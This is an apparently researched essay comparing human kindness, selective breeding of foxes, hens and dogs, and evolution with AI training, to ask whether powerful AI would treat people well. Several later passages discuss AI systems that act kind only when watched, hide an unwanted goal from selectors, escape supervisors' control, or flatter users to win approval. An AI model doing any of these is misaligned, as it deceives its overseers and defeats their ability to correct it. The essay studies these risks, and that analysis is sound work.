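In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged Hutu to kill them. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this difference in reception to estimate that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. But the station also spread fear and told people that the government wanted them to kill, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of dehumanising language. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted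 killers, who mostly talked about fear of the rebel army and pressure from other Hutu.

Dehumanisation is also an incomplete explanation. Murderers often humiliate their victims, which would be pointless if they thought the victims had no feelings to hurt. Alexander Landry and colleagues (2022) analysed the words that Nazi propagandists used about Jews. Before the Holocaust, the propagandists wrote less and less about Jews as people who could feel. Once the killing had begun, they increasingly described Jews as planners and schemers. Describing victims this way makes them frightening, and frightened people may think of killing as self-defence.

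Sometimes the killers don't stop caring. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen shot some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Their commander, who wept over the order, told the men that anyone who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did so at once. Many of the others were sick or drank heavily afterwards, and some found ways to avoid further shooting. Most carried on, apparently because they didn't want to leave the killing to their comrades. Their superiors responded by giving much of the shooting to auxiliaries and sending more victims to the gas chambers, so that fewer of the policemen had to kill face to face.

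### Animals

No group of humans has ever been as far above another as humans are above chickens. Animals cannot vote, go on strike or take revenge, so R is close to zero except where the law protects them. For this reason, one commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* feared that an AI that copied human kindness would treat us as we treat ants.

According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that fishing kills another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern expands, calculates that about 99 percent of US farmed animals live in factory farms. A 2023 Gallup poll found that 4 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan.

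People don't buy factory-farmed products because they hate animals. Americans spend more than $100 billion a year on their pets, and in a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, 49 percent said they would support a ban on factory farming. Many of them must have kept buying its products.

Part of the explanation may be that people adjust their beliefs about animals to suit what they eat. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave volunteers either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about animals in what looked like a separate study. Those who had eaten the beef thought cows deserved less moral concern. It was one small experiment, but the result resembles dehumanisation, though without any propaganda.

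Animals are an imperfect stand-in for humans facing a powerful AI. They can't argue their case, and nobody designed us to look after them, whereas developers will at least try to make AI systems care about people. But the example does show that a species that is kind to its own members won't necessarily extend much of that kindness to creatures in its power.

### The widening of concern

The strongest evidence on the other side is that people have repeatedly protected others who had no power to make them do it. In the early 1790s, about 300,000 Britons gave up sugar because slaves had grown it. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and the navy then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that this campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for 60 years.

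The historian Seymour Drescher showed that Britain's sugar colonies were still thriving when the campaign for abolition began, contrary to Eric Williams's 1944 argument that abolition succeeded because they were losing their economic importance. But concern for the slaves was not the only cause of abolition. The slaves of Haiti freed themselves by war, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament to end slavery in most of the empire two years later. Parliament then paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had owned. Slavery is now illegal almost everywhere, yet the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

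Animals cannot revolt, so laws that protect them are clearer evidence of concern. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union outlawed the barren battery cage for hens from 2012, and California's voters approved minimum space for hens, pigs and calves in 2018 by a large majority. In 2024 South Korea passed a law ending the dog-meat trade. But world meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, and as a result far more animals live in bad conditions now than before most of these laws existed.

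The widening of concern also offers only limited reassurance that values are robust. Another participant in the *Pretty Good* discussion observed that our growing emphasis on preventing harm looks like drift from the morality people started with, whatever process first shaped it, as they became more capable. An AI whose values changed as much as European views on slavery did between 1700 and 1900 might end up kinder than its developers or much worse, and they could not count on the change being for the better.

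### An agent with no equals

A third participant thought the interesting question was why people have stayed nice as they became more capable, since an AI would need to do the same. Humanity has gained enormous power over nature, but that power is spread among billions of people who can still restrain each other. Even dictators have all had to sleep, trust guards and grow old. Leopold also depended on officers, shippers and buyers of rubber, and an international campaign eventually forced him to give up the Congo.

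No human has ever been able to do without everyone else, but an AI system far more capable than humans might be able to. R would then be close to zero for everything it did, and its treatment of people would depend almost entirely on α. The human record cannot show how large α would have to be for the system to treat people well, or whether α would last, because no human has come close to having that much power.

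A very powerful agent might not be kind to people, even if leaving them alone meant giving up only a tiny share of what it had. G in the inequality would be small, but it is also small for many of the things people do to animals. Keeping hens out of cages adds a few cents to the price of an egg, yet most of the world's laying hens are still in cages.

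## What does selection aimed at gentleness achieve?

Most people might treat others badly if nobody could restrain them, but a few probably would not, and an engineer might need to imitate only those few. Pope's observation that picking the kindest of 1,024 people takes only ten bits of selection is therefore encouraging. He thinks it suggests that a modest change in the genes and experiences behind kindness could make people much kinder.

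Kindness varies a great deal among people, so small changes to the human body apparently do affect it. By contrast, nobody can fly by flapping their arms, and the best of 1,024 people is no better at it than the worst, so such changes are unlikely to produce flight.

The argument from variation depends on where selection starts. People vary in kindness because differences in genes and upbringing act on brains that can already care. A system without that capacity might not vary in kindness at all, just as people don't vary in their ability to fly. One reader wondered whether the argument implies that it would be best to draw minds at random from all possible minds. Nearly all of those minds would presumably care about nobody, though, so they would differ less in kindness than people do.

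The critic in *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* who doubted that people are kind to weaker creatures guessed that between one person in a billion and one in 10 million is reliably kind (30 to 23 bits). In a world of eight billion people, that would be between eight and about 800 people.

### From a kind person to a kinder generation

Finding a kind person is easier than producing more of them. Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

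R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, R is how far their offspring will exceed that average, and h² is heritability. Twin studies of altruism and empathy have estimated heritability at about 0.2 to 0.56, so 0.3 is a reasonable value to try.

If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest of 1,024 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If both parents are that kind and the heritability of kindness is 0.3, their children will average 0.3 × 3.2, or about one standard deviation, above the original population. A typical child will then be kinder than about 84 percent of people, which is far less exceptional than one in 1,024. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things they don't pass on through their genes, such as having a patient grandmother or being tested on a good day.

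Breeders get around this by repeating the process. If they breed from the top fifth of each generation, the parents exceed the average by about 1.4 standard deviations and the offspring by 0.42. After 14 generations, the average animal would be nearly six standard deviations above the original average, about as far as a one-in-a-billion individual in the starting population. A few hundred animals per generation could be enough, but only if heritability and variation stay the same, which they rarely do.

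AI developers can avoid some of this loss by copying a trained model exactly, including everything it has learned. If the model really is kind, its copies are equally kind. If developers instead train a new model with the same method, they are closer to the breeder's position, because part of what made the first model kind may have been chance.

### Selecting good actors

These calculations assume that we can measure kindness. Pope concedes that it may be hard to select for niceness itself instead of a more accessible proxy. If the correlation between a test score and real kindness is r, the top scorer among 1,024 people will on average be only 3.2 × r standard deviations above the mean in kindness. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 standard deviations, which about one person in 18 reaches.

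Selection becomes less reliable if some candidates are only acting kind. Suppose that one person in 1,024 is kind enough to pass a very demanding test, and that one in a hundred is a calculating person who can behave perfectly whenever anyone is watching. Among 1,024 candidates, about ten actors and one kind person will pass, so someone who chooses at random from those who pass has one chance in eleven of getting the kind person. Only a test that actors fail can improve those odds, because testing more candidates increases the number of actors and the number of kind people who pass by the same proportion.

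### Foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and took it over after his death. They started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade, those that put up with petting got the middle one, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people got the highest.

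In the sixth generation, a few pups were so eager for human company that the researchers added a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". These pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs. In later years, the researchers typically bred from no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept contact with them brief, so that any change would come from genes.

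| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70–80% |
| 58th (2017) | About 70% |

The figures for the sixth and 58th generations come from Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, which also describes a test of whether the change was genetic. The researchers had bred a second line of foxes for aggression, and they swapped embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive female growled at her tame foster pups when they ran to greet people, then picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

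The foxes became tame more slowly than the breeder's equation predicts. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the differences in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. With that heritability and the strict selection of the later years, average tameness should have risen by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, it actually rose by about 0.3 standard deviations per generation between the sixth and tenth generations, and by 0.05 per generation over the next ten. The researchers may have used up the most helpful gene variants early. To avoid inbreeding, they also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which would have diluted the tame line.

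After 58 generations of selection, about three in ten foxes still fell short of the top grade, although even the lowest grade of selected foxes was tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. This result would not satisfy an engineer who needed every system to meet the top standard.

### Were the foxes wild to begin with?

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Those farmers chose foxes mainly for their fur, but calm animals were thought to breed better in captivity, and a photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding an apparently relaxed fox. Belyaev then picked the calmest descendants of these farmed foxes, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations.

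Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting among gene variants the population already had. They don't deny that the tame foxes differ genetically in behaviour. They mainly dispute the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selection for tameness also produces floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Foxes with some of these features already existed in Canada, and such features can become common by chance in small populations. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that their criteria for the syndrome are too strict. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut also disputes their account of the founders, although she accepts that a small minority of farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive.

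For alignment, the foxes' origin matters more than their ears. Their origin suggests that selection worked quickly because some foxes were already fairly calm around people. When Belyaev's institute tried the same thing with wild river otters, only eight of the 50 animals it caught contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up. This fits the objection to Pope's argument, since a few bits of selection can achieve a lot where the trait already exists in some form, but perhaps very little otherwise.

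Selection seems to have changed how afraid the foxes were and when they became afraid, with ordinary learning then producing much of the rest of their tameness. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but tame pups do so at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the level of stress hormones in the tame foxes' blood was little more than half that of other farm foxes, and it later halved again. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that, in a separate comparison with Finnish farm foxes, foxes from a tame line were more willing to eat with a person nearby and had less stress hormone even after someone caught and held them.

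### Hens

Laying hens in crowded cages often peck each other to death. In an experiment that began in 1982, William Muir tried to breed hens that could live together. He put the daughters of each cock together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how well it survived and laid (Muir 1996, *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*). The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone.

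The obvious alternative, breeding from the best layer in each cage, can reduce egg production. Suppose that a bullying hen lays 20 more eggs a year by keeping her eight companions away from the food, and that each of them lays five fewer. She is the best layer in her cage, so the breeder chooses her. If her daughters inherit the habit and fill a cage of nine, each gains 20 eggs and loses 8 × 5 = 40, so she lays 20 fewer a year than she would in a cage without bullying.

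ProSocial World (2016) reports that when Muir bred from the top layer in each cage, the hens were extremely aggressive after several generations, and only three hens survived in one cage of nine. This result is less well documented than the group selection. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) used a commercial strain and an unselected one for its comparison. But the general effect is not limited to hens. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes a study of flour beetles in which selection between groups changed group size, while selection between individuals had no effect.

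Muir's method worked partly because the hens in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, so a hen with a gene for attacking her companions often killed hens that carried the same gene. In the final generation, a hen caged with others was about as safe as a hen caged alone. That is a great improvement in welfare, but it doesn't show that the hens cared about each other, because hens that simply ignored each other would have been just as safe.

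### Is tameness caring?

Belyaev and Trut graded foxes by how they responded to a human hand, and the grade did not measure whether a fox cared about the human's welfare. A fox can lose its fear of people, or enjoy their company, without caring what happens to them. When Trut's team tested tame pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at each other as they competed for the handler's attention, apparently because they wanted to be petted.

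Trut gives one example that suggests more. In 1974 she moved into a small house with a tame fox called Pushinka. One evening, Pushinka heard footsteps, ran towards a night guard and barked at him like a guard dog, which she had never done before. Trut took this as loyalty, but Pushinka had pups and a home of her own to defend, and one incident can't show whom she was protecting.

Dogs are a better test because people have bred them for far longer. Breeders have usually removed dogs that attacked people, and most pet dogs are gentle. But the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that dogs still sometimes bite, disobey and resist going to the vet. Cattle and pigs also still fear death after thousands of years of breeding, although farmers would find them easier to slaughter if they didn't. Breed is also a poor guide to an individual dog's behaviour. *Ancestry-inclusive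 dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill et al., 2022) found that breed explained only about 9 percent of the differences in behaviour between dogs.

Joshua Van Bourg and colleagues came close to testing whether dogs care in *Pet dogs release their trapped and distressed owners* (2020). Sixty owners each climbed into a large box with a light door and cried for help, and 20 of their dogs opened it. Many of the others probably didn't know how, since only 19 dogs opened the box when they had seen someone drop food into it. But 16 dogs opened it when their owner sat inside calmly reading aloud, so most of the rescues could reflect a wish to be near the owner. The dogs whined more when their owners sounded upset, which suggests that the distress affected them, though it may only have frightened them.

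Even real affection of this kind might not be enough in a powerful AI. Suppose dogs became far more intelligent than people and could arrange the world as they liked. They might keep us as beloved companions, or they might create better owners who never went to work and never tired of throwing a ball. Dog breeding never selected for dogs that would respect people's wishes when these conflicted with their own on that scale.

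### Evolving the rewards themselves

Breeders of foxes and hens change inborn drives without knowing what those drives are, but computer simulations let researchers select the drives directly. Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that learn from an inherited sense of good and bad. They compared populations that could both evolve and learn with populations that could do only one or neither. Those that did both lasted longest. Surprisingly, learning without evolution worked better than evolution without learning, apparently because chance is more likely to produce useful judgement than a useful set of actions.

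Ackley and Littman also noticed a problem they called shielding. Once a creature is born with good habits, it behaves well whatever its inherited judgement, so selection stops correcting that judgement. A population could avoid predators by instinct while its inherited sense of good and bad drifted. The same could happen when people select AI systems by their behaviour, since a system with good habits can have bad motives that the selector doesn't see, even if the system isn't trying to hide them.

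*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), by Jane Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, came closer to evolving concern for others. Agents played simple video games in groups of five. In one game, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a river, which brought the cleaner no reward. In the other, apples grew back only if players left some nearby apples unpicked, so greedy players ruined the orchard for everyone.

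Each agent learned from the apples it collected and from an inner reward, which a small network calculated from how well all five players were doing. Over many generations, the program copied the more successful networks with small changes, so selection could make an agent value other players' success, ignore it or dislike it.

| Who played together | What selection favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
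| Random agents, no inner reward | Agents that collected the most for themselves | Little cooperation |
| Random agents, each with its own inner reward | Agents that collected the most for themselves | Little cooperation |
| Agents that had recently been about equally cooperative | Agents that collected the most for themselves | Cooperation |
| Random agents that shared one inner-reward network | Reward networks whose groups collected the most in total | Cooperation |

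An inner reward for others' success could not spread when agents met at random and selection acted on each one separately, because selfish agents took advantage of those that had it. It spread when cooperative agents met each other or when selection depended on the reward's effect on the whole group. Biologists have found much the same conditions for the evolution of altruism, and Muir likewise selected his hens by how the whole group did.

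This is encouraging for developers, who can choose such conditions deliberately. But Wang and colleagues also gave the network a direct measure of how each other player was doing. In a game about apples, that measure is a simple count, so the simulation started with a large part of the problem already solved.

### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

AI developers are like breeders in that both decide what behaviour to reward and in what surroundings. Parents have less control, because a child's brain may reward bullying or cheating even if the parents disapprove. Developers also have advantages over breeders, since they don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, and a model learns more about what people want from human writing than a dog's genome could contain.

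In *The Selfish Machine*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich use the comparison to answer Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI systems would favour selfish ones. They distinguish blind selection from guided selection. Both satisfy the usual definition of natural selection, but blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures because selfishness usually helps them survive and reproduce. In domestication, which is guided selection, humans decide which animals reproduce, and a dog that attacks people may leave no offspring.

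On this account, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since some people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control, or "went feral", could become very dangerous. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), which argues that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to this route to selfish AI, since natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works as well in computers as in living things.

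The distinction is useful, but guided selection is guided only by what the breeder measures. Someone who breeds from the hen that lays the most eggs in each cage can end up with bullies without wanting them. A company that kept whichever AI system earned the most money, or pleased users most, could likewise select for selfishness without meaning to.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selfishness building up over generations. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a system could accidentally acquire an unwanted goal in training, selfish or not, and then have a reason to hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument doesn't rule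 out a disaster of this kind and say only that natural selection would not be the cause.

Breeders have never had to worry about animals faking gentleness. A month-old fox pup that licks an experimenter's hand doesn't know that the experimenter is deciding whether it will breed. If pups did know, and could control their fear well enough to pass, 58 generations of the same test might have produced foxes that were very good at passing it but not necessarily gentle.

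## How far does training an AI system resemble evolution?

Unlike a fox pup, a language model may have been trained on a good deal of text about how people select and train systems like it. Its developers can also change any of its parameters, whereas a breeder can't directly adjust a fox's brain to make it less fearful. The first difference works against the developer and the second helps, so evolution and training have to be compared feature by feature.

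| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| What each step uses | Who left surviving offspring | Failed predictions, pleasure and pain | The slope of the loss for every parameter |
| What the next generation gets | Genes | Whatever people teach or write down | Code, data and, if the developer likes, the parameters |
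| Does the learner already have the wanted concept? | No | Often, because adults can explain it | Usually, if the model has read human writing first |
| Who can inspect and correct it? | Nobody | Parents and others, from outside | Developers, from outside and partly from inside |
| What counts as success | Surviving descendants | What inborn circuitry marks as good | Whatever the developer measures |

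### How much each step teaches

Selection and gradient descent are closer relatives than they look. Suppose that a genome is a list of numbers θ, that each offspring differs from its parent by small random mutations with variance σ², and that individuals leave descendants in proportion to their fitness f. The average genome then changes in one generation by about

Δθ ≈ σ² ∇f / f

This is a step up the slope of fitness, just as gradient descent takes a step down the slope of the loss. Real selection follows the slope only roughly, because genes are made of discrete letters and some mutations are more likely than others.

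The two processes differ much more in how they find the slope. An animal's success is a single result for all its genes together. Measuring the slope for eight billion parameters one at a time would take about eight billion trial runs. Backpropagation, which modern training uses, calculates all eight billion slopes with roughly the computation of three runs.

The amount of feedback also depends on the task. A model that predicts the next word fragment out of 50,000 can gain up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, from each one. Natural selection gets at most two bits per generation from a family in which two of eight children go on to reproduce. A model that works on a task for hours and is then graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit for the whole attempt, so feedback in this kind of training is nearly as sparse as in natural selection.

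A trained network can also store far more information than a genome. The constrained part of human DNA holds at most about 72 megabytes, and a model with eight billion parameters holds more than a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, that gradient descent can learn many more patterns than natural selection could, and they call this the most important difference they know of. But if a small genome helps by discarding accidental quirks, as the experiments with compressed networks suggested, a network with room for every quirk doesn't get that benefit.

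In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that developers have another advantage over evolution because they train the whole system directly, whereas selection could shape people's values only through the genome. Yudkowsky had concluded the opposite, that gradient descent is less precise than natural selection and will make alignment harder than it was for evolution.

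Developers can access every parameter of a model without understanding what the parameters do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares a model's parameters to a person's DNA, and reports the book's view that engineers know even less about how parameters produce behaviour than biologists know about DNA. Developers can still do things no parent can, such as testing a thousand copies of a model in a thousand situations and discarding the version that behaves badly.

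### Who plays the part of evolution?

Turner asked why developers couldn't copy whatever in the human genome leads people to care about real things, such as their dogs. One critic answered that developers choose only an architecture and a training procedure, and that the procedure then sets the network's parameters. On this view, developers design the counterpart of evolution, not of the brain, and they can learn little from evolution except what to avoid.

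Turner replied that the genome doesn't choose a brain's connections either. It sets up a learner and some rewards, as a developer's code does. If the code corresponds to the genome, a training run corresponds to a childhood, and evolution corresponds to the search for good code.

Turner seems right about what happens inside a single training run, but his critic's objection still applies to the search for good innate drives, which developers have to carry out themselves.

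How someone draws the comparison may also depend on their position in an older dispute in psychology over how much of the mind is learned. Answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to them. If genes supply most of a mind's content, an adult is a fairly direct product of selection, much as a trained network is a direct product of gradient descent. But selection built only the system that learns if most of that content comes from learning.

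In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman gives reasons to doubt that training is much like a childhood. People keep learning while they act, whereas developers usually train a model first and then use it. A broadly capable model also needs an Internet's worth of text, far more than any child could read.

### Did evolution fail for reasons of its own?

In a prize-winning 2023 essay, Pope argues that evolution's results had causes that AI training doesn't share. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. Once people could teach their children, passing on even one part in 10,000 of this learning was enough for culture to accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes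 did.

Pope thinks this release of wasted learning explains why humans gained power so suddenly. AI developers have no comparable waste to release, because they put most of their computing into one large training run instead of spreading it across millions of short-lived models. Researchers have tried placing one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process than in the outer, and later researchers got similar results after removing nearly all of the inner process.

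He also argues that a woman in Seoul today learned her values from modern experience, because her brain started learning at birth. Pessimists treat ancestral Africa as the place where people were trained and the modern world as the place where their training broke down, but she did not learn her values as a forager and then move to a city. Contraception therefore shows that the same kind of learner acquires different values from different experience, which is less alarming than values that break down after training.

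Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's failure by the same route only by building a learner whose rewards ignored the developer's aims, giving it about a billion times more learning than the outer process received, and never intervening. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers can learn nothing from its cars exploding.

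Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. A model could start pursuing its own goal by accident, and it would have to outpace its supervisors only by enough to escape their control, not a billionfold. He was also not reassured that modern people learn afresh. If values depend so heavily on the details of experience, he argued, they will also depend on details that developers change with every new model. He imagined a world where civilisation had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone living there would be less worried about AI, he argued, so our actual history must be some evidence for worry.

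Pope answered that his conditions described only a repeat of evolution's failure by the same mechanism, and that AI could go wrong in other ways. He set out his view of the evidence in terms of Bayes' rule:

new odds of G = old odds of G × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

E is humans' sudden gain in ability together with their break from genetic fitness. G is the hypothesis that a general law makes this happen whenever one optimisation process builds another. Soares's argument works only if E would be unlikely without such a law. Pope thinks evolution's peculiar arrangement made E almost certain anyway, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and E hardly changes the odds of G. Pope considered Mowshowitz's imaginary world close to impossible. He was also baffled by the complaint about training details, because he couldn't see where a system's values would come from if not from those details.

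Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, challenged the assumption that we know why humans advanced so far beyond other animals. Animals could pass on what they learned long before language, including through imitation and teaching. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it, which Kulveit takes as a sign that copying was already well developed. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that other species didn't gain more from it. He suggested that the decisive event might have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process in which ideas compete and spread. One reader objected that the older channels are far weaker than speech, since a beaver's dam, for example, benefits its young but doesn't teach them to build a better one.

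Kulveit's doubt matters because it changes how strongly the human case supports a general law. Suppose that what happened to humans had a 90 percent chance if there is a general law and a 60 percent chance if there isn't. Someone who started at even odds would then give the law a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Under these assumptions, the human case is weak evidence for the law, and certainly not enough to support a confident forecast of disaster.

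Pope's reasoning also weakens the case of optimists who rely on the fitness comparison. If peculiar causes explain why people stopped maximising their descendants, peculiar causes such as kinship and shared childcare may also explain why people are kind. Mowshowitz complained that Pope cites parallels with humans when they point to good outcomes. Pope defends the parallels by arguing that brains and AI systems share mechanisms, such as learning from failed predictions, that play a similar role in both. This argument supports the lifetime comparison, but leaves the fitness comparison as very weak evidence for either side.

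### Why false beliefs get corrected and wrong values may not

One of the pessimists' arguments doesn't depend on the human case, although Yudkowsky uses that case to illustrate it. He writes that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief.

Imagine a model that answers medical questions. It has learned a false belief, that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and a wrong goal, to win the patient's approval instead of helping. The false belief makes it predict the wrong words when it reads case reports, and each failed prediction produces a slope that moves the parameters towards the truth. Now suppose that in every training case the patient approves of good advice. Write h(x) for the answer of a model that wants to help and a(x) for the answer of one that wants approval. If

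h(x) = a(x) for every training case x

then both models have the same loss, and nothing in training favours the helpful one. They part company only when a patient wants bad advice.

The gap can widen after training. A system that keeps learning can continue to test its beliefs, because a bridge built on bad physics falls down. It can't discover by experiment that it has the wrong goal, since the right goal and the wrong one are both compatible with every fact about bridges and drugs. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect abilities to carry over to new conditions further than good behaviour does.

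The contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp within training itself. A false belief that never leads to a failed prediction survives, just as a wrong goal does, and developers can correct a wrong goal if they think of the right cases. For example, they could include patients who demand a dangerous pill and reward the model for refusing. But someone has to correct values deliberately, and can do so only for situations they foresee and can judge, whereas failed predictions can correct beliefs without anyone intervening.

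Millidge, whose theory of empathy relied on learned reward models, has argued the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still tell an AI not to make one. A model can therefore learn human preferences about things far beyond its own ability.

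He is probably right about knowledge of preferences, but knowing what people prefer is different from being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that one can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. A model could similarly predict what a friendly person would do without being friendly.

### A designer who went away

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison. He says evolution can show that something is possible for learning processes in general, but that category is too broad to predict how a particular one will behave. He replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional minor goddess who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness.

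Ev gives people a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives to steer it. For example, she makes injuries painful so that people avoid them, and sugar pleasant so that hungry people eat. She tests this design in the Africa of the time, adjusts it until people behave roughly as their fitness requires, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

Humans still have the drives evolution gave them, as Sotala would point out, but a designer who had built those drives to spread genes would be surprised by much of what people do. They take Ozempic to suppress hunger and birth-control pills to avoid having children. Curiosity, which evolved to make people explore their surroundings, now keeps them indoors playing video games. Evolution never made people want genetic fitness for its own sake, and this mattered little until they could remake their surroundings.

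The story gives developers the role of a designer instead of a blind process, so Pope's objections to the evolution comparison mostly don't apply to it. It also shows a way caring could fail. Byrnes observes that technology tends to satisfy our drives more and more directly, as ice cream satisfies our taste for sugar. Our deepest values come from social drives, which until now only other people could fully satisfy. Artificial friends may change that for humans. An AI with humanlike social drives might likewise find or build something that satisfies them better than we do.

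But developers need not be absent for 100,000 years, as Ev was. Byrnes therefore thinks much depends on how far an AI learns without supervision. He means a cycle of producing new ideas, judging which make sense and building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper, for example, would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep creating conditions that nobody had trained it for.

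If people take part in every turn of the cycle, they can say what they think of each new possibility as it appears. Byrnes believes many optimists imagine this arrangement because it is how people were using AI. In 2025, he judged that public models couldn't yet run the whole cycle to any significant degree, a judgement that may now be out of date. His argument depends only on someone eventually building systems that can run the cycle without people, and companies have an obvious incentive to build them.

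Good motives might also survive the cycle. An AI studying a protein could apply its inventiveness to the protein and never to new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes does not expect this by default, but he does not consider it hopeless either. Developers might do better than Ev by attaching a system's motivation to a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing. However, Byrnes knows of no precedent for such a motive lasting through endless new ideas, and he leans towards pessimism.

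He also suggests that we could give AI systems social and moral drives we approve of, then accept whatever they come to want on reflection. Parents do something like this with their children. He doesn't think current training leads to this by default, and developers would have to get the drives right first.

One reader objected that Ev had given people only a few crude desires, whereas a language model learns from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. The reader also expected abilities to grow gradually enough for developers to correct each generation of models before the next. Byrnes replied that none of this had yet been tested in the situation that worried him, because models that depend on people for new training haven't gone through the change he describes. He is right that success with supervised systems doesn't settle the matter, but it is still some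 evidence, because Ev had no such rich description of what people want.

### Squirrels, beavers and alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's supplement, illustrates the argument with squirrels. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it had worked out that winter was coming and that it would need food to survive and have young. But its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could reason this way, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts.

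Beavers show that such an urge can fit its purpose poorly. They plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similar urges in AI systems, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time. They cite chatbots that flatter their users, even users who are losing touch with reality. The training data fits both "do what helps" and "do what makes people say you helped", and they think models have learned the second. They conclude that AI developers play the role of natural selection, not of engineers, because developers reward behaviour without knowing what produces it.

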